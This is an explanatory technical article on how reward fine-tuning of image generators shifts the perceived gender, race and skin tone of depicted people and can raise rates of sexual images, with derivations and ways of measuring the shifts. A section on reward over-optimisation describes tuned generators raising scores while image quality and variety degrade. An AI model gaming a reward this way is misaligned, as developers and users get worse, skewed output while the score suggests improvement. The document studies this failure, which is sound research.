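# Demographic shifts and harmful content caused by reward fine-tuning of image generators

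## How image generators are fine-tuned on learned rewards

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first pre-train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting base model can draw most of what the collection contained, but the quality is uneven and the pictures follow the prompt only loosely. Many developers then train the generator further so that its images score higher on a reward model, a network that gives an image (usually together with its prompt) a single score to predict human preference, prompt match or beauty. Some skip the reward model and train directly on records of which images people preferred. Both methods count as reward fine-tuning. They tend to make the pictures more detailed, more polished and closer to the prompt. They can also change the perceived gender, race and skin tone of the people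 in the pictures, and how often the pictures are sexual or otherwise harmful.

### From noise to a picture of someone

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues explain in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2026). To make a new picture, the program starts with random noise and passes it through the network repeatedly, typically 40 or 50 times. Each pass removes a little of the noise, guided by the prompt.

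*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the more direct method that flow models use. Training blends an image with noise in varying proportions, and the network learns the velocity, which is the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the model starts with noise and follows that direction backwards in small steps. In the standard procedure, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt produce the same picture.

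A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", describes a person without specifying gender, race or skin tone. Each image must still show a particular person, and the starting noise determines who that is. The model therefore produces a distribution of people for a neutral prompt. From a thousand different starts, it might produce 700 doctors whom viewers perceive as men and 300 whom they perceive as women. Such attributes can only be perceived, since a depicted person has no true identity to check against. The base model's proportions come from its training data, including the stereotypes in it, and any later training that favours some images over others can change those proportions.

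### From choices to a score

A reward model learns to imitate human judgements, which come from preference data. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these judgements through a web application. A visitor typed a prompt, received two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. Each record contains a prompt, two images and the visitor's choice.

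To turn such records into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired contests from the 1950s. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give it in a form equivalent to this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two images for the same prompt. Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 1.0. For this gap of 0.5, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 62% of the time. A gap of 2 would raise the prediction to 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. The training penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the image the person chose. With the gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.47 if the person chose A and 0.97 if the person chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many thousands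 of choices.

Only the differences between scores from the same scorer are meaningful, because adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. A 23 from one scorer therefore can't be compared with a 0.37 from another. The training data also records which image people chose, but not why. If people on average pick the image with warmer light, a younger face, or less clothing, a network that predicts their choices well will score images with those features higher, whether or not the prompt mentioned them.

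### The scorers in common use

A handful of scorers recur across the research, and most descend from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web and released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and it places both in a common space. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) explains that the cosine similarity between an image and a text in this space measures how well they match. On its own, CLIP predicts human choices poorly. A large version reached 60.8% accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore, which Kirstain's team built from the Pick-a-Pic data.

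The LAION aesthetic predictor, named after the organisation behind a large open image collection, is a small network on top of CLIP's image features. It rates an image's beauty from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. It also helped clean the pre-training data of Stable Diffusion, the open generator that most of this research starts from, so a base model can already somewhat favour images the predictor rates highly before any reward fine-tuning.

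PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 were all trained on human comparisons of images, but each used a different group of people. PickScore's comparisons came from Pick-a-Pic users, who judged images they had requested themselves. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a data-annotation company and had them rate each image for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the candidates. For HPSv2, Wu's team recruited 50 labellers without special training in art and used ChatGPT to remove style words from user-written prompts. Their paper covers the first version, HPSv2.0, and predates HPSv2.1, which has since become a frequent training reward.

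VQAScore is the probability that a network that answers questions about pictures says "Yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) present it in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. Their own version of the network, CLIP-FlanT5, uses no preference data.

| Scorer | Training data | Underlying network | Source |
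|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captioned web images | CLIP | Wu and colleagues |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Ratings of photographs (AVA) and of generated images (Simulacra) | CLIP-L | Wu and colleagues; Kirstain and colleagues |
| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts | BLIP | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | 583,747 choices by 4,375 users | CLIP-H | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2.0 | 798,090 choices on 433,760 images, of which 645,090 choices for training | CLIP-H | Wu and colleagues; Lin and colleagues |
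| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | About 665,000 public question-and-answer examples | CLIP image encoder with the FlanT5 language model | Lin and colleagues |

ImageReward is the only scorer in the table without a CLIP component. It is built on BLIP, another vision-language network. If CLIP links certain faces with the word "professional", PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor may all have inherited that link, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

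Since 2025, developers have been turning to multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, as reward models. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field. *HPSv3* (2025) still returns a single number, learned from large-scale preference data. VisionReward scores several fixed dimensions, and one version of UnifiedReward writes out its reasoning before scoring. AutoRubric-T2I derives one set of weighted rules from preference data and has a separate model check every image against them. RubricRM itself writes a new rubric for each prompt, scores both candidate images from 0 to 4 on every line, and adds up the weighted results. A person reading such a rubric would notice a rule about how a face should look. But the scores still come from a network trained to agree with human choices, so they could reflect a preference that the rubric doesn't state. *Personalize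 at Test Time* (2026) still uses older data, fitting individual reward models to the choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

### What the training maximises

The methods differ in how they use a reward, but most of them can take the same objective as their reference point. In the notation-free version of the formula that the survey by Liu and colleagues gives, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ base model)

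The average is over prompts and the images that the tuned generator makes for them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each image from the tuned model, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the base model, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model concentrates on images that the base model would seldom produce. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. With β at zero, nothing in the objective prevents the generator from making only the highest-scoring image it can find for each prompt. The objective has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the base model.

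In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) added the KL penalty because a generator trained on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose skills it gained in pre-training. The divergence between two distributions of finished images cannot be computed exactly, so they penalize the divergence at every denoising step and prove that the sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. The penalty is not specific to demographics, but it keeps the generator close to the base model's mix of people, whether or not that mix was balanced.

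### Ways of using a reward

Policy-gradient methods treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator takes the prompt and the current noisy image and produces a slightly cleaner image. The reward model scores only the finished image, and the algorithm then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. Because the algorithm needs only the score, the score can even come from a text reader or an object detector. DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues published in 2023, and DPOK, from the same year, established this approach on early versions of Stable Diffusion.

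Current practice relies heavily on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from language-model training. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in its use for images and video since mid-2025. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images and the reward model scores them. If four images score 21, 22, 22 and 23, subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives "advantages" of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the denoising steps behind the last image more likely and those behind the first less likely, with a limit on how much can be gained by changing these probabilities in one update. Because of the division, scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02 would give exactly the same advantages. A slight but consistent preference for one kind of face could therefore steer training if the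 images in a group differ in little else that the reward model scores.

GRPO requires variation in the steps it samples, but a flow model's steps are deterministic. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at each step, in a way that in theory leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. It also cuts the number of steps during training from 40 to 10 to save time. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, presents a similar method for diffusion models, flow models and video. It omits the KL penalty by default.

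Another family of methods, which includes DiffusionNFT, trains on finished images. The generator completes its images, the algorithm adds noise back to them, and the network learns to denoise towards the high-scoring images and away from the rest. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say these methods train faster, but warn that many of them measure change against a recent copy of the generator instead of the original. This lets the generator drift far from the original in short stages.

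When the reward model is a differentiable network, as all the CLIP-based scorers are, training needs no trial and error, because backpropagation computes how each weight in the generator should change to raise the score. ReFL, the method in the ImageReward paper, denoises up to a randomly chosen late step, between the 30th and the 40th of 40, jumps from there to a predicted clean image, scores that image and sends the gradient back through that single step. Xu's team add the ordinary pre-training loss to slow overfitting. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which can send the gradient through the entire chain of steps. Clark's team found, however, that using only the last step made the most efficient use of computing time. In their test, DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than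 DDPO.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on the recorded pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen image against that of the rejected one, both relative to the base model. The loss still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces each image's score with β times the logarithm of its probability relative to the base model. Stability AI applied Diffusion-DPO, a version for diffusion models, to Stable Diffusion 3. With DPO, the generator learns any slant in the recorded choices directly from the pairs.

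Rewards can also be used without changing the generator's weights. Noise optimisation adjusts a single image's random starting noise to increase its reward. Clark's team point out that this needs no training but makes each image slow to produce, since the search begins again for every prompt. Best-of-n selection is a cruder method that generates n images and keeps the one with the highest reward. With PickScore as the reward, human raters in the Pick-a-Pic study preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports improvements with VQAScore from as few as three candidates, and Xu's team picked from 64. Selection only changes which of the base model's images the user sees, so if the people in the selected images differ systematically from those in the full set, the reward scores caused the difference.

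### When the score rises and the pictures do not improve

A reward model only approximates human judgement. Reward over-optimisation, which most papers call reward hacking, occurs when further gains in score worsen the qualities the score is meant to measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, one with visible defects such as warped objects and one without. HPS gave the sound image the higher score in 53% of the pairs, ImageReward did so in 68% (counting ties as half), and the LAION aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, which is below chance. Fine-tuning a generator on such a score does little to discourage these defects.

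Flow-GRPO reports a different failure, in which the tuned model loses variety. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, which raised the average score on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.41 without a KL penalty and to 23.31 with one. The two tuned models scored similarly on automatic measures of image quality. Without the penalty, however, the images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results. The penalty preserved variety but made training take longer.

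This is a loss of diversity, which scores that grade one image at a time cannot measure. That may explain why Xue and colleagues found minimal differences in performance when they left the penalty out. The collapse in the Flow-GRPO experiment was also invisible in the average scores and appeared only in a comparison of several images for the same prompt. DanceGRPO showed a more visible kind of over-optimisation. Tuning the generator FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but lowered results on GenEval, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right colours and positions, from 0.659 to 0.561. It also tended to give pictures an unnatural, "oily" look. Adding CLIP as a second reward raised the GenEval result to 0.687. Over-optimisation remains an open problem, according to *PAST* (2026).

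### Demographic drift and harmful images

Demographic drift is a change in the perceived gender, race or skin tone of generated people, caused by optimising for reward, when the prompt does not specify those traits. It overlaps with loss of diversity but can occur without it. For example, a generator could still draw thousands of distinct faces while the share of women among its doctors fell from 40% to 20%. Like diversity, that share can only be measured across many images, so the average reward can keep rising without alerting the developer to the change. The effects spread with use, because one tuned model may supply illustrations, advertisements and teaching material to people who did not choose the demographic mix and see only a few images at a time.

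The other harm is a rise in sexual, violent or otherwise harmful pictures, especially in response to prompts that did not ask for them. Base models already produce some because their training data contained such material, as Lamba and colleagues note. Reward fine-tuning could raise or lower the rate. ImageReward's annotators rated harmlessness, but Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some sexual and other unsuitable material stayed in Pick-a-Pic after filtering. An increase would expose users, including children, to images they did not request. If the increase is mainly in pictures of women, an ordinary request for a picture of a woman at work may return a sexualised one.

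## How a small difference in reward changes who is depicted

The objective with a KL penalty of strength β has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much a given slant in the reward would change the mix of people in the pictures. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this objective as the standard one for image diffusion models.

### The tuned model as a reweighted base model

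For a fixed prompt, let p_base(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x, and r(x) the reward of that image. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p_base(x) )

Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the two sums become one:

−β Σ p(x) log( p(x) / [p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β)] )

The values in square brackets do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

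p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of p*, the objective is β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* maximizes the objective.

Each image's probability is therefore its base probability times a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how sensitive these probabilities are to β. If two outputs are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the one with the higher reward more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

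DPO has the same target distribution, because solving the formula for r(x) gives, up to a constant, the expression DPO uses in place of a score.

### From images to groups

To find a group's new share, we add up p*(x) over all images in which viewers perceive a member of that group:

new share = base share × M / Z

M is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's images of the group, and Z rescales the shares so they add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* suggests by its title that the base share can be read as a prior and M as the evidence.

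Suppose the base model draws 80% of its doctors as men and 20% as women, and the reward scores for images of women have the same distribution as those for images of men, but shifted down by a fixed gap. The ratio of women to men starts at 0.25, and fine-tuning multiplies it by exp(−gap/β).

| Reward gap against the minority | Multiplier on the ratio | Minority share after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
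| 0.5β | 0.61 | 13.2% |
| 1β | 0.37 | 8.4% |
| 2β | 0.14 | 3.3% |

Such gaps can reflect preferences that hardly anyone would notice. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.04 means that people choose the higher-scoring image 51% of the time. This gap lowers the minority share to 19.4% when β is 1, to 8.4% when β is 0.04, and to 3.3% when β is 0.02. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the effective gap harder to determine. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a raw gap of 0.005 counts as 0.5.

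A reward gap in the minority's favour raises its share, and a gap of 1.39β would bring the 20% group to 50%. If rewards have the same distribution in both groups, M is the same for both and the shares stay at 80/20 whatever the value of β, even if individual images differ widely in score. A reward model with no slant would therefore preserve the base model's imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly point out that, among equally rewarded individual outputs, weakening the penalty does not increase the share of those the base model seldom produces.

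M depends on everything in the images that the base model draws, not only the gender of the person shown. If the base model draws female doctors smiling more often than male doctors, and the reward model gives smiles higher scores, the share of women will rise even though gender itself has no effect on the score. Matched images would show no gap in that case, because they hold the smile constant.

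### Groups with more variable scores

Shares can also move when the average scores are equal. If a group's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its factor is

M = exp( μ/β + σ²/(2β²) )

The second term arises because the exponential adds more weight to an image above the mean than it takes from an image equally far below. Suppose both groups have the same mean, but the standard deviation is 0.5β for the majority and 1β for the minority. The minority's share then rises from 20% to 26.7%. If the developer halves β and the scores stay the same, it rises to 52.8%. Even if the minority's mean is 0.25β lower than the majority's, its share still rises to 22.1% at the original β. A measured gap in average scores is therefore not enough to predict which group's share will grow.

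Assuming a normal distribution is convenient but becomes inaccurate when β is small. Under the formula, tuning raises a group's average score by σ²/β, which is two standard deviations when σ = 2β and ten when σ = 10β. The base model makes practically no images ten standard deviations above the average, so training is unlikely to find any. Scores such as cosine similarities also have a maximum, which a normal distribution does not. If errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the average of exp(r/β) can be infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate such errors.

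### Choosing the best of several images

Best-of-n selection has no β, but its effect on a group's share has simple bounds. If every majority image outscores every minority image, a minority image is selected only when all n candidates show the minority. For a minority with a 20% share and n = 4, the probability is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. If every minority image outscores every majority image, a minority image is selected whenever at least one candidate shows the minority, which happens 59% of the time. Smaller gaps give shares between these bounds. For example, if scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the minority's mean is half a standard deviation lower, its share falls from 20% to 12.6%.

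*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit. When a person picks one of K images with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the selection can raise an image's probability at most K-fold. This limits how much a favoured group can gain from one choice, but it does not similarly limit how much a disfavoured group can lose. Such choices already enter training data. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, offers four images per request, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only those that users chose to enlarge.

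### Rare harmful images

The group formula applies to both harmful and harmless images. Suppose 0.5% of the base model's pictures for some prompt are sexual, and they all score higher than the rest by the same amount. A gap of 1β raises their share to 1.3%, and a gap of 2β raises it to 3.6%, about seven times the original rate. The same 2β advantage would take an 80% group to 96.7%, a relative increase of only a fifth, because a common group has less room to multiply. Best-of-4 selection could raise the 0.5% to at most 2.0%.

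If the reward model scores sexual images 2β lower than other images, their share drops to 0.07%. The share never reaches zero while β is positive and rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which is about scoring reasoning steps, proves that anything the base model can produce remains possible at the optimum. The paper presents this as a guarantee against collapse, but the guarantee is weak in practice because an output can be 10^43 times less likely than another and still have a nonzero probability.

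### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers rarely train to this optimum, and many do not use the objective that leads to it. DDPO, for example, has no KL penalty. Developers who do use a penalty have to find its strength by trial and error (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*). According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Clark's team compared ways to limit over-optimisation with DRaFT and found that reducing the strength of the small set of weights added during fine-tuning worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping. The formula does not give the resulting shares for any of these procedures, but it still suggests which way a score gap will push those shares.

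Without a penalty, the length of training can play the role of β. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse a flow model that repeatedly trains on its own images, weighted by reward. If each round multiplies an image's probability by a weight w, then N rounds multiply it by w^N, before rescaling. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-scoring image. To prevent this, they penalise the Wasserstein-2 distance from the base model, which takes less computation than the KL divergence in flow models.

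Ferbach and colleagues found that when users choose among very many images, t rounds of choosing and retraining have the same effect as KL-penalised tuning with β = 1/t. If images of the minority always earned 0.5 less reward than images of the majority, the minority's share would fall from 20% to 13.2% after one round, 8.4% after two, 3.3% after four and 0.17% after ten. They did not study pictures of people, but when they tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, it amplified the biases of the reward.

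Fresh reference data can stop this process. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which users' tastes also shift towards what the model shows them. If the model trains only on images that users selected, whichever option has an initial advantage eventually takes over. Adding enough reference data in each round instead leads to the same stable mix of options from any starting point. The developer can choose that data to preserve particular attributes.

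Differences in reward are not even necessary for one group to pull ahead during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner that adjusts a separate weight for each outcome. When it maximises average reward, the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes as follows:

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

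Here a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose 50% of a model's images are flawed, 40% are good images of men, and 10% are good images of women, and that all the good images get the same reward. Both good outcomes then have the same positive a, but the update for men is four times as large, so the men's lead grows. If every image had the same reward, a would be zero for every outcome and the equation would predict no change.

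Sinha and colleagues tested GRPO on a grid with several equally good destinations, and it put most of its probability on one of them. Their other tests used language models and molecules. An image generator uses the same weights for all images, so the equation can't predict how large the effect will be.

Collapse can also change demographic shares by chance. If a generator collapsed to five equally likely images, drawn at random from a base model with an 80/20 split, there would be a 33% chance that none showed the minority. A second training run might produce a different mix, so a researcher would need several runs or a wide range of prompts to attribute a shift to the reward model.

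Image generators can lose variety in faces when they are tuned on a reward. Chen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, then used a face-recognition network to compare the faces in images generated from prompts that asked for varied identities. Their similarity score, where lower means more varied, rose from 0.280 for the base model to 0.348 with DanceGRPO and 0.391 with Flow-GRPO, and some of the faces were nearly identical. Adding CLIP as a second reward lowered the scores to 0.252 and 0.276, slightly better than the base model's. The loss of variety therefore depends on the reward as well as the training method. These scores measure how alike the faces are, not whether any perceived gender or race became more common.

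### Preference collapse and matching regularisation

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for tuning that virtually eliminates a minority preference. They argue that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If people choose one output 51% of the time and another 49%, maximising reward alone produces the first every time. With a KL penalty at β = 1 and a base model that favours the first output 80 to 20, the result is 80.6 to 19.4, because the base model's skew carries over. Using other divergences of the same family does not remove the skew.

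Their alternative, preference matching, drops the comparison with the base model and adds a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of an output's probability. At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to exp(r), so the two outputs get 51% and 49%.

Applying the method directly damaged the text. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text is to a language model, was about 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 with the KL penalty. Xiao's team attribute this to the huge number of meaningless responses, to which the method still assigns some probability. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses with a high enough probability under the base model. This version reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on Llama-2-7B.

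Xiao and colleagues tested the method only on these two language models. The same difficulty would arise with an image generator, since most possible arrangements of pixels are noise, and computing the exact probability of a finished image takes a lot of computation. Matching annotators' preferences is also a different goal from demographic balance. If annotators preferred men to women as doctors 70% of the time, a model that matched them perfectly on those two options would draw men 70% of the time.

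## How demographic shifts and harmful images are measured

Researchers detect demographic drift by generating many images from the same neutral prompts with the base model and the tuned model, labeling the people in them, and comparing each demographic group's share between the two sets. Each step introduces errors, some of which can be mistaken for drift.

Error due to chance is the easiest to calculate. If 20 of 100 images show women, the 95% interval for the generator's true share is 20% ± 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about ±8 points. Comparing two models is harder because both shares vary by chance. If the true share fell from 20% to 10%, 100 images from each model would barely be enough to detect the change, since the interval around the difference would be about ±10 points. With 1,000 images from each, it would be about ±3 points. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of 8,100 generated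 images, treats 16 of its 80 combinations of occupation and model as only indicative because they lie within 9.8 points of an even split.

Prompt wording also affects the results. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) found in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* that Stable Diffusion's gender shares differed markedly between prompts that mean nearly the same, such as "a person" and "an individual". A fair comparison therefore uses identical prompts for both models.

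### Labelling people who do not exist

FairFace, a widely used classifier, labels the gender, race and age of a face. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested it on the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of real people. It labeled gender correctly 97% of the time and race 90% of the time. It was less accurate on the Indian and Latino portraits, so the team merged those groups with Middle Eastern faces into one category. On faces from eight image generators, its gender labels were nearly perfect. The study's 19 human raters identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A measured change in the share of Latino faces is therefore less reliable than a change in the share of Black faces.

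Other classifiers do worse, and their errors can be lopsided. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated faces from prompts that stated a race and gender, cropped the images to the face, and ran three gender classifiers on them. The table gives the percentage each classifier got right when the prompt specified only race and gender.

| Faces | FairFace | InsightFace | DeepFace |
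|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.8 | 80.9 | 51.1 |
| Men, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9 | 87.5 | 99.6 |
| Women, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 99.8 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| Men, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 100 | 89.8 | 100 |

DeepFace's errors also depended on expression and grooming. In faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it classified 68.7% of "happy" women as women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones.

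At the error rates in the table's first two rows, DeepFace would label 74% of the faces in a gender-balanced set as men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used DeepFace and found 76.4% men. The paper argues that only an implausibly large error in one direction could account for this result, but Doh's team measured an error of about that size and in that direction. However, one of the paper's authors checked 50 of its images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, so DeepFace was probably much more accurate on the paper's images than on Doh's. Hair and clothing, which Doh's team had cropped out, may have helped.

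*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also reports lower error rates. On pictures of small groups from two recent generators, FairFace and CLIP identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time and race 95% to 96% of the time. DeepFace reached 93% for gender and 88% for race. These tests on generated faces count a label as correct if it matches the prompt. A generator asked for "three Black women" may draw less ambiguous faces than one asked for "three doctors", so accuracy could be lower on images from neutral prompts.

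Some researchers classify the person in an image by asking a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked one called LLaVA whether the person was male and kept only the images for which it answered yes or no. Several models can also be combined by majority vote. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting helps less when the models share errors, which is likely if they were trained on similar web images. High agreement doesn't rule out shared errors, because models can agree on a wrong answer. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) also reports that one study found the model BLIP-2 failed to classify gender in pictures of several people.

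*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) measures resemblance instead. It uses photographs from the Chicago Face Database, grouped by the race and gender that the subjects reported, and averages the CLIP features in each of eight groups, such as Black women or Latino men. It then labels each generated image with the group whose average is closest by cosine similarity. The reference groups therefore reflect how people describe themselves, but every image must be assigned to one of the eight, however weak the match. CLIP's features also reflect clothes and background, which differ between, for example, an image of a doctor in a hospital corridor and a studio portrait.

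Human labels most directly capture how people perceive someone in an image, but they are slow to collect and people disagree. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged the gender of people in sexual images and agreed on 95.6% of the images. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.776.

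Some critics object to labelling generated people by race and gender, because these are social categories with which people identify themselves, and invented people cannot do that. The supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score* warns that automated labels risk reinforcing the idea that appearance determines race or gender. Of the 36 studies that Wan's team surveyed, only six looked beyond two genders, and critics cited in the survey point out that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. One alternative in the survey counts visible items such as trousers instead of assigning gender. The argument for labelling is that viewers do see these people as men or women, Black or White, and that without such labels nobody could document the harm if a generator stopped drawing one group.

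### Skin tone

Skin tone avoids the question of identity, and for that reason Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, measure it instead of race. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. A program can also calculate the individual typology angle (ITA) from the colour of the skin:

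ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

L* is lightness from 0 to 100, b* measures yellowness, and a higher individual typology angle (ITA) means lighter skin. Nizam and Davis cropped each face, computed its ITA and converted it to a Fitzpatrick type. They repeated the analysis with the Monk scale and got consistent results.

Abdel Magid's team considered measuring skin tone but rejected it because the estimates were highly sensitive to lighting and shading and ignored features such as hair texture. For example, skin with L* = 58 and b* = 18 has an individual typology angle (ITA) of 24°, in the band usually called "tan". If brightening the picture raises L* to 62 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle becomes 34°, in the lighter "intermediate" band. Reward fine-tuning often changes lighting, so a tuned model could seem to have replaced darker-skinned people when it had only lit the same people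 more brightly, although a viewer might not see much difference between the two.

### How labelling errors distort a shift

If a classifier's accuracy is known for each group, its effect on a share follows from a formula in the paper by Teo and colleagues:

measured share = true share × accuracy on this group + (1 − true share) × error rate on everyone else

Classifier errors can make a demographic shift look smaller than it is. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time for both women and men. When 20% of the people in the images are women, it labels 26% as women (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). When the true share falls to 10%, it labels 18% as women. The measured share falls by less than a third, although the true share has halved.

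Solving the formula for the true share removes the distortion. Teo and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on hand-labelled generated images. Even with a classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimate of one generator's gender share was off by 4.98% of its true value, and the correction reduced that error to 0.62%. Several earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 2.35% or less, smaller than the uncorrected error.

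The correction works only if the error rates hold for the images being measured, and fine-tuning can change those rates. DeepFace recognised a much larger share of the women generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 than of those generated by 2.1. If fine-tuning made faces easier to classify to the same degree, the measured share of women would rise from 10.5% to 15.3% even if the true share stayed at 20%. Researchers can guard against this by checking the error rates on a hand-labelled sample from each model.

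Classifier errors distort results even more when a study follows individual images and reports how many "changed" group. If 20% of images showed women and the 90% accurate classifier labelled every image twice with independent errors, 35% of the images first labelled as women would be labelled as men the second time, even though the images were the same. Only 12% of those first labelled as men would switch. Images appear to move towards the majority because many of those first labelled as the minority were mislabelled. In practice, a classifier tends to repeat its errors on similar images, which reduces the effect. Comparing the two directions of movement does not reveal it, so a study needs a control, such as images altered by a procedure unrelated to people.

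### Reducing many shares to one number

When there are several groups, researchers often summarise their shares in a single measure. In the formulas below, p is a group's share and K is the number of groups.

| Measure | Formula | Range for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from equal shares | √Σ(p − 1/K)² | 0 (equal) to 0.866 (one group only) |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0 (one group only) to 1.386 (equal) |
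| Simpson's index | Σp² | 0.25 (equal) to 1 (one group only) |

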